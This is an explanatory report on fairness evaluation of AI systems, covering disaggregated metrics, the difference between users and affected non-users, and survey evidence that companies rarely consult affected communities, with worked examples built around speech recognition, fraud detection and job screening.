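# Fairness evaluation of AI without access to affected communities and domain experts

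## What a fairness evaluation decides, and whose knowledge it needs

A fairness evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats or serves some groups of people worse than others. Companies run these tests on their own products, and outside researchers and public bodies run them too. Before measuring anything, testers have to decide which harms count, which groups to compare, and what it means for the system to work well. The people affected by the system and experts in the field where it operates could help with those choices, but testers often speak to neither group.

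The usual method is the disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group instead of as one average. Suppose that a company sells a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, and measures it by word error rate: the words that the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the words that the speaker said. For 90% of speakers the rate is 5%. For the other 10%, who share a regional accent, it is 25%, or about one word in four. If everyone speaks the same amount, the average is

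0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%,

which looks like a decent product. A smaller group disappears more thoroughly. If the accent speakers made up 2% of the total, the average would be 5.4%.

The recogniser is a made-up example, but researchers have found similar gaps in products on sale. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) cites the Gender Shades project, in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that three commercial gender classifiers performed differently by gender and skin tone. It also cites work by Koenecke and colleagues on racial disparities in commercial speech-to-text systems.

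### Five decisions

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices involved in a fairness evaluation, including why, when, and how to run it and who should do so. It draws partly on clinical trials. Madaio and colleagues adapted the process for a study of thirty-three practitioners from ten teams. Seven of the teams then attended workshops, where the researchers asked them to decide five things in turn: what good performance means and which metric expresses it, which uses and settings to cover, which people and groups to compare, what data the comparison needs, and how to tell whether the system behaves fairly.

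Speech recognition has a standard metric, word error rate, but a team evaluating fairness still has to decide what counts as good performance. Word error rate gives a dropped "um" the same weight as a dropped "not", and it doesn't measure how much trouble a mistake causes the speaker. Someone who can type can fix a wrong word by hand, while someone who dictates because they cannot type may have to correct it by voice, using the program that made the error. A team could instead count the errors that change the meaning, time how long people take to reach a usable text, or record how many give up. Choosing among these measures takes some knowledge of what people do with the text afterwards.

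For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, the choice of metric also determines whose harm the evaluation counts. A fraud detector's false alarm blocks an honest person's payment, and a missed fraud costs somebody else money. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that before choosing any metric, a team should gather the concerns of the people around a system and turn each into a "construct", an explicit definition of what to measure. One of their examples, which they place under fairness and equity, starts from the question of who keeps benefiting from the system and who is taking on new risks. They think it is unclear whether the usual measures of disparity, calculated from a model's outputs, reliably track the answer.

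A team also has to choose which uses and settings to test. The recogniser may cope with one person reading aloud in an office but fail on a bad phone line, or when callers switch languages mid-sentence. An average score can hide these failures. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of language-model rankings, that aggregate metrics obscure differences between subject areas and between users' purposes as well as between demographic groups. Some of what the team needs to know about uses and settings is recorded in policies and logs, which software can summarise. Holmes and colleagues warn that the rest is tacit (informal workarounds, time pressure, incentives) and that a team usually has to talk to people to learn it. For example, care workers may dictate their notes in the car because the rota leaves them no other time, which a manual won't mention.

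A fairness evaluation can miss a gap in performance if it compares the wrong groups. Suppose the company compares men with women and young speakers with old, and the regional accent is equally common in all four groups. Each group then has an error rate of 7%, and the recogniser passes. To find the gap, somebody has to know that the accent exists and that it matters. Testing every possible group is impractical because the combinations multiply, a difficulty that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) treats as central to work on unequal performance. Six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 combinations, and a thousand test speakers spread evenly across them would leave about sixteen in each. So a team has to choose which groups to compare. To choose well, it needs to know which differences put people at a disadvantage where the system will run, and standard census categories may not include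 those differences.

The fourth decision is what data to use. Madaio and colleagues say an adequate dataset needs enough examples from each group, labels for group membership, realistic variation within each group, and labels for anything else that might affect performance, such as the lighting in a photograph. For the recogniser, recordings of twenty accent speakers reading a script in a studio would meet the requirement for group labels but not the one for realistic variation, because people read aloud differently from how they speak in conversation. Labelling also depends on whether speakers would describe their accent in the company's terms and whether they can safely identify themselves. An undocumented migrant has reason to refuse, and if many do, the dataset will lack their speech.

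An evaluation must also decide when a difference is unfair. Suppose the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for most speakers and 25% for accent speakers, and an update lowers these rates to 2% and 12%. The gap has halved from twenty percentage points to ten, but accent speakers now meet six times as many errors as everyone else, up from five times. To judge whether the update made the recogniser fairer, an evaluator needs to learn from accent speakers what people can do with a text that has 12% of its words wrong.

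Even a large gap between groups may be misleading. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome and ask how the best possible predictor would score in each group. In an invented example of the problem, a model sorts patients into high-risk and low-risk types and flags the high-risk patients for a scan. In every group, half of the high-risk patients and a tenth of the low-risk patients have a disease. Half of the people in group A are high-risk, compared with a fifth in group B.

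| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 25 | 10 |
| Ill and missed | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the ill whom the model flags | 83% | 56% |

A disaggregated evaluation would show a gap of 27 points, even though the model estimates each patient's risk as well as its inputs allow and high-risk patients get the same treatment in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues examine six simple ways groups can differ in the data. Optimal prediction guarantees equal rates of missed cases and false alarms across groups in only one, where the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in every group. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the model does not use group membership as an input.

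Pfohl and colleagues still regard disaggregated evaluation as critical, but they want testers to state their assumptions about what causes the differences between groups and to adjust the comparison so that it compares similar people. For example, if clinics in one district seldom diagnose the disease, their records will list ill people as healthy, and a model trained on those records will score highly for repeating the mistake. Testers cannot detect this bias from the data unless they know how it arose. A nurse in the district might know, and so might the patients the clinic sent home. The consequences matter as much as the causes, because Pfohl and colleagues treat fairness as a matter of how a policy that relies on the model affects people, not as a property of the model itself. If being flagged leads to a free scan, the group flagged less often has grounds for complaint, but if it counts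 against an insurance application, the group flagged more often does.

### Customers, users and affected non-users

The term "stakeholder" is too broad to identify who holds this knowledge. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) takes its definition from an international engineering standard, which covers any person or organisation with "a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". That includes investors as well as patients. Madaio and colleagues use a narrower term, "direct stakeholder", for anyone who uses or operates a system, or who is directly affected, by choice or not, by someone else's use of it.

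Direct stakeholders who operate the system are users, and those who never operate it are affected non-users. The customer is whoever pays for the system, and may or may not be a direct stakeholder. A freelance writer who buys the recogniser and dictates into it is both customer and user. When a money-transfer service uses a fraud detector, the customer is the company that runs the service, and a person whose payment the detector blocks is an affected non-user. An affected community is a group whose members share an exposure to a system's harms, whether or not they use it. The accent speakers are an affected community in which some members dictate into the recogniser and others only phone a call centre that transcribes them.

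Older writing defines direct stakeholders more narrowly. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning reserve "direct" for those who interact with a system or its output, which makes patients indirect stakeholders in a medical records system. They were criticizing designers for neglecting patients, but the label "indirect" makes that neglect easier to excuse. The broader definition suits fairness work better because a system may do the most harm to people who never use it.

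A domain expert, such as a nurse, linguist or welfare caseworker, has professional or scholarly knowledge of the field or the groups concerned. Lived experience is knowledge a person gains by being in the situation the evaluation is about. In *Appendix A* to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the US standards agency NIST similarly lists domain experts, end users, and affected individuals or communities separately, and notes that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system. The wording may change because NIST is revising the framework, and the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

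Hiring pulls these roles apart. Holmes and colleagues work through the case of a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to fill safety-critical control-room jobs with the help of a screening tool from an outside supplier. The operator is the customer. Its human-resources (HR) staff are the users: they see a ranked list of applicants and put questions about it to a chatbot. The applicant is an affected non-user. (Had the chatbot interviewed applicants, they would be users too, though still not customers.)

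HR staff can say whether the tool saves them time, but they are unlikely to notice a good candidate in position 140, because under pressure they may never scroll that far, and the candidate sees only a rejection. An experienced controller is the domain expert on what the job demands. Holmes and colleagues include people who may be affected among those whose views a team should gather. But in their example, the interviews that set the purpose of the evaluation are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Applicants are easy to leave out because, unlike the people interviewed, they don't work for the customer.

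A hospital might buy a program to summarise consultations. The hospital is the customer, the doctor is the user, and the patient is an affected non-user whose treatment may depend on what the summary leaves out. A doctor can judge which omissions would change the treatment, but a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell what is missing. If the summary leaves out the patient's remark that the pain comes at night, the patient could notice. An evaluation that asks doctors to rate summaries for readability would miss that omission.

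One person can also hold several roles. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans for the area where she lives, which makes her both a user of the simulation and a resident affected by the plan. A doctor who uses the summariser is also a domain expert, and may be a patient at the same hospital. So a team needs to note which role someone is speaking in. If it asks this doctor only about the screen layout, it has consulted a user but not a patient, even if the doctor is both.

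### Four meanings of access

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products and found that they have begun to engage with users and domain experts, though often with friction. "Access" can mean at least four things, and how much friction a team should expect depends on which one it wants.

Access can mean finding people. A company that recruits two hundred people with a particular accent to record sentences has some of the data it needs, but it still doesn't know which errors trouble them. To learn that, it has to talk to them, which is a second kind of access. One long conversation may be enough to show that word error rate is the wrong metric. A third kind, working with people over time, is more demanding. The speech recogniser changes with each update, people find new uses for it, and speakers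 who know the team can report problems that nobody thought to ask about in the first interview. Finally, access can mean letting people decide, for instance, whether an error rate of 12% is good enough to launch. Their power can range from one vote among many to a veto, and a company may have excellent access in the other three senses without giving them any say in the decision.

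## Whom AI companies consult and whom they leave out

AI companies consult people outside their development teams, but mostly those who will use the product. Public bodies and charities that publish guidance on AI want them to consult many more people. To find out how far practice falls short of such guidance, Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. They asked about AI development as a whole, so companies may have involved fewer or different people in any particular fairness test.

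### What the guidance asks for

The 29 organisations include UNESCO, the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and several government bodies. Kallina and colleagues left out guidance written by companies because they wanted to compare company practice with what outsiders expect of it. They collected the documents' reasons for involving stakeholders and sorted them into five benefits.

| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | What it would involve |
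|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | Affected communities help decide what a system is for and how it works |
| Understanding the setting | 26 | People who know the setting explain what a principle such as fairness means there |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Marginalised groups point out discriminatory results before launch |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | People learn how developers build a system and what it can do |
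| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Outsiders audit the system, and people report harms after launch |

A company can learn about a setting by interviewing the people in it, but to rebalance power it has to let those people decide something. Just as many organisations want to rebalance power as want to learn about a setting. The counts show how many organisations hope for each outcome, but they aren't evidence that involvement achieves it.

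### Whom developers involve

Kallina and colleagues asked each survey respondent about one system they had worked on, so that the answers would describe experience rather than ideals. Among outsiders, respondents had most often involved typical end users (58% of respondents), followed by domain experts (23%). Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affects such people. 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affects it.

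Only 11 of the 130 respondents had involved end users at particular risk, whom the survey counted as a separate category. The figure for end users is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a company can interview dozens of typical users of a speech recogniser without meeting anyone whose accent the system transcribes poorly.

The gap for non-users and the public is also wider than the figures suggest, because the respondents who involved a group were often not the ones who expected to affect it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages published by Kallina and colleagues.

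| Group | Involved the group, among respondents who expected to affect it | Involved the group, among the other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

Of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, 36 had not involved any affected non-users. The survey did not distinguish harmful effects from other effects. Eight respondents reported involving affected non-users but did not say that their system affects non-users, so some respondents probably read the categories loosely.

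Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two columns for any group. They conclude that involvement was independent of whether a system affects the group, which goes further than their data allow. Respondents who expected to affect non-users were somewhat more likely to involve them, and with so few cases the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in the opposite direction to 17 points in this one. A survey would need about 600 people in each column to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of five points. In the row for end users, a difference of 16 points was also not statistically significant, yet hardly anyone would infer that developers don't care whether a product affects its own users.

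The survey may have missed a modest link between affecting people and consulting them, but it found that most developers who expected to affect non-users or the public had consulted neither group.

It is hard to say how well these figures describe the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for related skills, such as coding, and then asked people about their AI experience. Of the respondents, 82% were men and 84% lived in Europe. The largest group, 37%, lived in the UK. More than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. The ten interviewees were nine men and one woman, and six of them lived in the UK.

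These figures could be too low or too high. A junior programmer may not know that a colleague in another department interviewed patients, which would make involvement look rarer than it is. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who care about it, in which case involvement is less common in ordinary practice. I would not rely on any single percentage, but the difference between 58% and 11% is large enough that it would remain even if both figures were off by a good deal.

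### When the outsiders arrive

Companies tend to bring outsiders in late. The most common methods in the survey were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), in which people try out some version of the product. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came in the later stages, once the team had something to show. None described setting the system's purpose with its intended users or with non-users it would affect. Nearly all said their own management, or the customer's, had set the purpose, and only three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

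Consulting people late matters less for fairness evaluation than for design, since teams often evaluate late anyway. People who join at the testing stage could still help choose the groups to compare or say which errors cause harm. But a usability test only checks whether participants can operate the product, so it excludes people who will never use it. A usability test of the rail operator's tool for screening job applicants could show that HR staff find the ranked list confusing, but no applicant would take part. A company that relies on this method will leave out affected non-users even if nobody there objects to consulting them.

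Specialists in ethics or user research seldom decide whom to involve. Respondents most often named the developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and the internal legal team (35%) as the people who decide. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named user-experience researchers, who study how people use a product.

### Signs of change, and their limits

Deng and colleagues give a more hopeful account. Their review appeared in August 2026 and covers research published up to August 2025 on "responsible AI", a term that covers work on fairness, safety, transparency and similar aims. Before 2022, researchers found that practitioners thought it important to engage users but rarely did so. Since 2023, studies have described companies that ask users to help test and audit products, or that use complaints made to customer service in their audits. Companies that develop AI for healthcare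 have brought in clinicians and medical ethicists.

The review and the survey largely agree on the details. Deng and colleagues also find that teams mostly involve users after settling the core features, and that users' views often reach developers through user-experience researchers. In the review, the outsiders that studies mention most often are end users, domain experts and data annotators (the workers who label data for AI systems), but not people who are affected by AI systems without using them.

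The apparent progress may be overstated, because more studies can describe a practice without more companies following it, and a company that lets researchers observe its work with users may be unusual. For an earlier study, cited by Kallina and colleagues, Groves and colleagues deliberately chose practitioners who favoured public participation. These practitioners knew what good practice looked like but rarely reported any at their own workplaces.

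The word "stakeholder" can also make consultation look broader than it is. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries about how they arrive at fairness requirements, the conditions software must meet to avoid discriminating. Ten said they gather requirements from stakeholders and experts. The examples include weekly meetings with supervisors, brainstorming among staff and discussions with the client. One data scientist described meeting the finance department to keep bias out of a model, for instance by not using "special abilities" (apparently meaning disability) as an input. No affected community appears in the quoted examples. If practitioners use the word this way, a company could report that it consulted stakeholders on fairness when its developers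 had spoken only to supervisors and clients.

The review and the interviews differ on how common fairness testing is. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in studies published after 2023 have established procedures for it. Boufaied and colleagues found that only three of their 26 interviewees used explicit fairness metrics. Twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, and eleven relied on general performance measures such as accuracy. One interviewee thought a model with more than 80% accuracy was fair, a mistake that disaggregated evaluation is meant to prevent.

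Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. Boufaied and colleagues did not mention fairness when they recruited, and most of their interviewees worked in teams of four to twelve people. Some of the studies in the review concern specialists whose job is to test AI for fairness, and Deng and colleagues note that startups find it harder than large technology companies to accommodate such work. A large firm may therefore have a fairness team while a small one has never discussed the subject. Even the large firm's procedure, however well run, may involve nobody from outside the company.

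All three studies contain little information about the companies behind today's most widely used AI systems. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed research on models that predict or classify, and they call for studies of generative AI at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

### Why paying customers come first

A company that sells software already talks to its customers to negotiate contracts, train staff and answer support calls, so asking them a few more questions takes little extra effort. Standard software development methods strengthen this habit. In agile development, the most common method, a team builds a product in short rounds and adjusts it with the customer. The 2001 manifesto that launched the method lists "customer collaboration over contract negotiation" among its values. In user-centred design,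 another popular method, teams study the people who will operate the product. Neither method gives a team much reason to look for people who will never buy or operate the product.

In the rail example, the supplier has more incentive to consult the operator's HR manager than to consult rejected applicants. If the manager dislikes the screening tool, the supplier may lose the contract. A rejected applicant brings the supplier no revenue, takes time and money to find, and might point out a fault that is expensive to fix and that the customer has never complained about.

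The motives practitioners report fit this account, though less neatly than Kallina and colleagues suggest. The most common reasons for involving people were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and their concerns (52%), followed by usability (48%) and a better fit with customers' expectations (41%). Far fewer respondents chose increasing public trust (14%) or giving agency to the people the system affects (11%). Kallina and colleagues count the first two reasons as commercial, but a developer could want to understand people's needs for other reasons. The interviews are stronger evidence of commercial motives, since nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to meet the needs of clients or users, or to find a product the market wants. One said that management cared only about whether customers were "going to buy it".

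Boufaied and colleagues similarly found that 16 of their 26 interviewees left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. Sixteen put new features ahead of fairness. Several explained that no client had asked for fairness. Four treated it as a core value, and some of those would postpone a deadline to protect it. If a team waits for the client to ask, people who are affected by a system but don't use it depend on the client to raise their concerns, and the client may not know about those concerns either.

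One reply is that wider engagement pays for itself. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often tell their managers that responsible AI protects the company's reputation, keeps customers' trust and lowers the risk of later legal trouble. This argument is convincing in some cases. If a fraud detector keeps blocking honest payments from one community, its members can switch to another money-transfer service, and the service they left can then drop the detector. A few early conversations with them would have cost less than the lost business. Kallina and colleagues think that two of the five benefits in the guidance, understanding the setting and anticipating risks, can also bring commercial gains. They estimate that current practice makes a medium contribution to both, though only for the groups that matter to revenue, and a very low one to rebalancing power.

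Legal risk does get managers' attention. Only 28% of survey respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. It is less clear that legal pressure leads companies to the people whom a system affects. Kallina and colleagues compared systems for regulated industries with systems for unregulated ones:

| Whom respondents involved | Regulated | Unregulated |
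|---|---|---|
| Internal legal or compliance team | 59% | 29% |
| External risk assessors | 17% | 2% |
| Affected non-users | 17% | 5% |
| General public | 3% | 5% |

The differences for lawyers and risk assessors were statistically significant. The difference for affected non-users, ten respondents against three, was not significant after correction for fifteen comparisons, though it may be real. There was no sign of an increase for the public. Hiring a lawyer may reassure a company worried about a lawsuit, even if the company has not met anyone who might sue.

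The business case also covers only harms that could hurt the company. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees told management about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and management responded only to the danger of bad press. The interviewee summed up the attitude as "we'll do a bit" when the numbers are at stake. Deng and colleagues cite several studies that raise the same concern, in which companies used fairness tools for publicity or adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. The people whom a company has the least commercial reason to consult may therefore be the ones who most need consulting. An applicant whom the screening tool ranked 140th usually does not know the reason for the rejection, and so is unlikely to sue or alert a journalist.

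Consultation can also threaten people inside the company. Seven of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that stakeholders may contradict what managers or colleagues believe the system should do. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said the main difficulty was persuading the company to act on what it had heard. Domain experts can be unwelcome for the same reason. In one healthcare study that Deng and colleagues describe, experts objected that the rush to market conflicted with medical ethics and patient care.

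Customers could give AI companies a reason to consult affected people. Deng and colleagues report that teams put more effort into responsible AI once buyers or users showed concrete interest in it. Their examples concern explainability, the ability to say why a system produced a result, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same holds for consultation. But if the rail operator refused to buy a screening tool until the supplier had interviewed rejected applicants, the supplier's revenue would depend partly on reaching those applicants, and it would have to work out how to find them.

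## Why affected people and experts are hard to reach

If the supplier of the rail operator's screening tool wanted to interview rejected applicants, it would first have to ask the operator for their names. The operator might refuse, since the applicants gave their details to get a job. Any applicants the supplier did reach would have little reason to help a company whose product had ranked them 140th. A team can face these obstacles even with its managers' full support. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 23% of respondents named their company's attitude as a barrier to involving stakeholders.

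### What practitioners in AI labs report

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of these obstacles inside commercial AI labs. The researchers, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine were practitioners at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were experts on participation at universities and a non-profit.

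The sample is small, and the researchers struggled to recruit it. They sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people declined outright, a couple of them because of burnout. Groves and colleagues think interviewees described so little participation at their own companies most likely because little was happening. The interviews therefore record what people who favour participation believe is stopping them, often before they have tried it. The study did not test what happens when an obstacle is removed.

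Interviewees repeatedly raised cost as an obstacle. Engagement takes staff time and money, and its benefits are hard to quantify in a way that managers can compare with other projects. One interviewee wanted to do more of it but expected that other work, such as making language models more truthful, would take priority. Another said that "you actually have to invest before you need something from people". For a team testing a speech recogniser, that means getting to know people with the relevant accents months before it has an error rate to show them, and few project budgets start that early. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues later reviewed, practitioners reported that their companies put responsible AI work behind other development, and fairness testers often had to work within a product team's timetable and budget.

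Many practitioners also lacked the skills, as they had no background in social science and had never worked with community groups. Someone who can calculate word error rates by accent may not know how to run a meeting with people who are angry that their bank's phone line can't understand them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and charities, heard much the same in its own interviews with practitioners. Its *Recommendations for Ethical Engagement in Practice* advises companies to hire from fields such as anthropology and community organising, because maintaining relationships with outsiders takes different skills from building models. Companies have been slow to do so. Deng and colleagues find that responsible AI teams are still short of people who work with users. The teams rely instead on existing user research and customer support, which rarely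 cover fairness, and affected people who don't use the product usually have no support line to call.

It was also unclear who was responsible for participation. In the labs that Groves and colleagues studied, projects started when a team hit a particular design problem, and overworked staff didn't know which colleagues had tried something similar. This may have improved since 2022. Deng and colleagues report that companies created more dedicated responsible AI posts in 2024 and 2025, though these teams remain much smaller than product development teams.

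Some interviewees held back from consulting people because they were afraid of exploiting them. They did not want to run a token consultation, and they felt they lacked the time and money to do a deeper one well. One described how a company can treat a few conversations as approval: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine". The same person recalled an instruction to go back to participants and get a different answer. Two interviewees used the term "participation-washing" for presenting consultation as shared decision-making when participants could change little.

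Refusing to run a shallow consultation can also do harm, because a team that can't afford a deep one will then speak to nobody and base the evaluation on its staff's guesses. For many fairness tests, a small consultation would be better than none. Paying ten people with a particular accent for an hour to explain which errors cause them trouble doesn't exploit them, as long as the company doesn't later describe them as its co-designers.

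Interviewees also saw little reason to publish what they had learned. One thought that describing a method in detail could give away intellectual property, and others worried about how publicity would reflect on the company. Teams can still engage without published accounts, but each company has to repeat the others' mistakes, which makes every other obstacle harder to overcome. Partnership on AI found no ready-made guidelines for teams to use. Labs may also have done more than outsiders know, and Groves and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

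### Products without a settled use

To recruit people, a team needs a rule for who is eligible, such as "applicants whom the tool rejected". "People whom a language model might affect" is too broad to be a useful rule, because customers can use the same model to write bedtime stories, summarise consultations and rank job applicants. Interviewees in product teams told Groves and colleagues that they got clear feedback because they could ask specific questions about a specific thing. Another interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

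People may not know that a model concerns them. One practitioner gave the example of someone who put a picture online in 2007 and could not have guessed that a developer would train a model on it more than a decade later.

A developer could recruit people for one use at a time, testing medical summaries with patients and then job screening with applicants, but what it learns in one round may not carry over to the next. A patient who can say which omissions matter in a medical summary has no special knowledge of job shortlists. No developer can cover every use, particularly if it launches a system in many countries at once, so somebody has to decide which affected communities to leave out.

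The difficulty eases after release, when the developer can see from its records what customers do with the model. But those records mostly describe the person typing rather than the person they are typing about. The interviews by Groves and colleagues ended soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is hard to say how labs handle this now.

### Suppliers who never meet the people concerned

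In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, 35% of the systems were for use inside a customer's organisation. The developer of such a system may never meet the people the customer uses it on. Kallina and colleagues list this among the problems research has yet to solve.

The chain often includes more than two companies. Suppose the rail operator's supplier built its screening tool on a language model from an AI lab. The lab can change how the model behaves, but it has never heard of the operator. The supplier knows the operator's HR staff but handles applications only on the operator's behalf. The operator has every applicant's phone number but can't alter the model. Deng and colleagues describe the same split, where one company wants to check its system for bias but another may hold the sensitive data it needs. They cite Cobbe and colleagues, who call the resulting combination of unclear responsibility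 and poor visibility an "accountability horizon". Few studies have looked at it so far.

Distance also makes it easy to pass on responsibility. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. One technology developer argued that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, because its creator can't know how others will use it. A builder can't foresee every use, but if the customer assumes that the builder has already checked the system, neither of them speaks to the people it affects.

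The supplier's one easy option is to ask the operator to forward an invitation to applicants. The supplier then learns an applicant's name only if that applicant replies. But the operator has to agree, and applicants have to believe that replying won't count against them the next time they apply.

### Secrecy before release

According to Deng and colleagues, managers are often reluctant to show outsiders an unreleased feature unless the company has a procedure for handling the risks, and practitioners are unsure which approvals they need. A confidentiality agreement may reassure managers, but it also stops someone consulted about how the feature handles their accent from asking neighbours whether they have the same trouble. Being able to ask them is part of why that person is worth consulting.

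Secrecy is a better reason for not showing people a product than for not talking to them. The speech-recognition team can keep its new recogniser secret and still ask people what goes wrong when they dictate or phone their bank. It could use those conversations to decide which errors to count and which groups to compare, so that only the test itself has to wait until people can see the product.

### Privacy and missing labels

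Deng and colleagues also report that restrictions on collecting demographic data make it harder to recruit from marginalised groups. If a company doesn't know which of its users belong to a group, it can't invite them.

Even a large company may lack demographic data on most of its users. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members, all of whom volunteered it in a survey. That is too sparse for general fairness measurement, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected figures showed which group the system favoured without reliably showing by how much.

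They settled on estimating instead. A standard method takes a member's surname and location and uses US census tables to work out the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories. Nobody receives a single label. If three members have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and the system serves only the first of them well, the group's estimated success rate is

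0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 70%.

LinkedIn combines these estimates with the survey answers, after changing some answers at random to protect respondents' privacy. With six categories, it keeps a true answer with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At an ε of 1.6, about half the answers would stay true, and each of the five wrong answers would appear about a tenth of the time. Anyone who saw the altered data could not be sure of a given person's answer, but could still estimate the totals. The fairness testing team holds the demographic data and the product team holds the system's scores. They use encryption to calculate group averages without seeing each other's records, then delete everything about individual members.

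LinkedIn can therefore measure a gap between groups whose members it can't list. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge known weaknesses in the surname method: the categories are narrow, accuracy varies with age, and errors in the probabilities can bias the measured gap. Surnames would also be a poor guide to a regional accent or a disability. The larger limit for a team that wants to talk to people is that the system, by design, never assigns anyone to a group. A team that finds a gap therefore can't use the system to invite people from the group that fares worse to an interview.

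Amendments to the EU's AI Act that loosen the rules on measuring bias came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A new article allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company may do this only if the processing is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must also limit re-use of the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. These limits would make it hard for a company to keep the data as a list of people to consult. Legal permission to hold the data also doesn't persuade people to provide it, least of all undocumented migrants.

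### Finding a hundred people

Without a list, a team can approach people at random and ask. Suppose that accent speakers are 1% of the population, that one in five of the people it approaches agrees to take part, and that it wants 100 participants. The number of approaches it needs is

100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2) = 50,000.

Of those 50,000 people, about 500 have the accent, and 100 of the 500 say yes. If each approach takes two minutes, approaching all 50,000 would take one person nearly ten months of full-time work.

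Even if a higher fee doubled the share of people who agree to participate, the team would still have to approach 25,000 people, and if everyone agreed it would need to approach 10,000. If the team wants only accent speakers who dictate because they can't type, and these are one in ten of the accent speakers, the original figure rises from 50,000 to 500,000.

Knowing where to look helps far more. Suppose a regional association has a mailing list and half the people on it have the accent. If one in five agree to take part, the team needs to approach only 1,000 people to recruit 100 with the accent. Teams turn to civil-society organisations, such as charities and patients' groups, because they can reduce the number of approaches this much. These organisations may also have the community's trust.

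People who seek help from an advice charity can differ from others affected by the same system. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly blocks payments by 1,000 people, and 100 of them go to a charity. Of those 100, 60 missed their rent or a bill because of the block, compared with 90 of the 900 who didn't go.

| | People | Missed rent or a bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the charity | 100 | 60 | 60% |
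| Did not go | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Everyone affected | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A team that recruits through the charity would conclude that most blocked payments cause serious trouble, and interviewing all 100 clients instead of 20 would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. The team could also underestimate the harm if the people in the worst trouble don't speak the charity's language or are afraid to walk in. A researcher who works with trafficking records made a similar point to Do-Ngoc and Carmel: changes in the number of recorded cases reflect changes in how many people organisations assisted, not in how many were exploited.

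How much this matters depends on what the team wants to learn. The charity's clients are a good place to start if the team wants to know what kinds of harm a blocked payment can cause. A handful of interviews would turn up the missed rent, but couldn't show how common it is. Recruiting through several different kinds of organisations would help a little, as would asking each one which people it doesn't reach.

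Intermediaries also answer to their funders. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who advises civil-society organisations, said that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor". If the AI company is the donor, the non-profit may hesitate to put forward its angriest clients.

### Experts who can't spare the time

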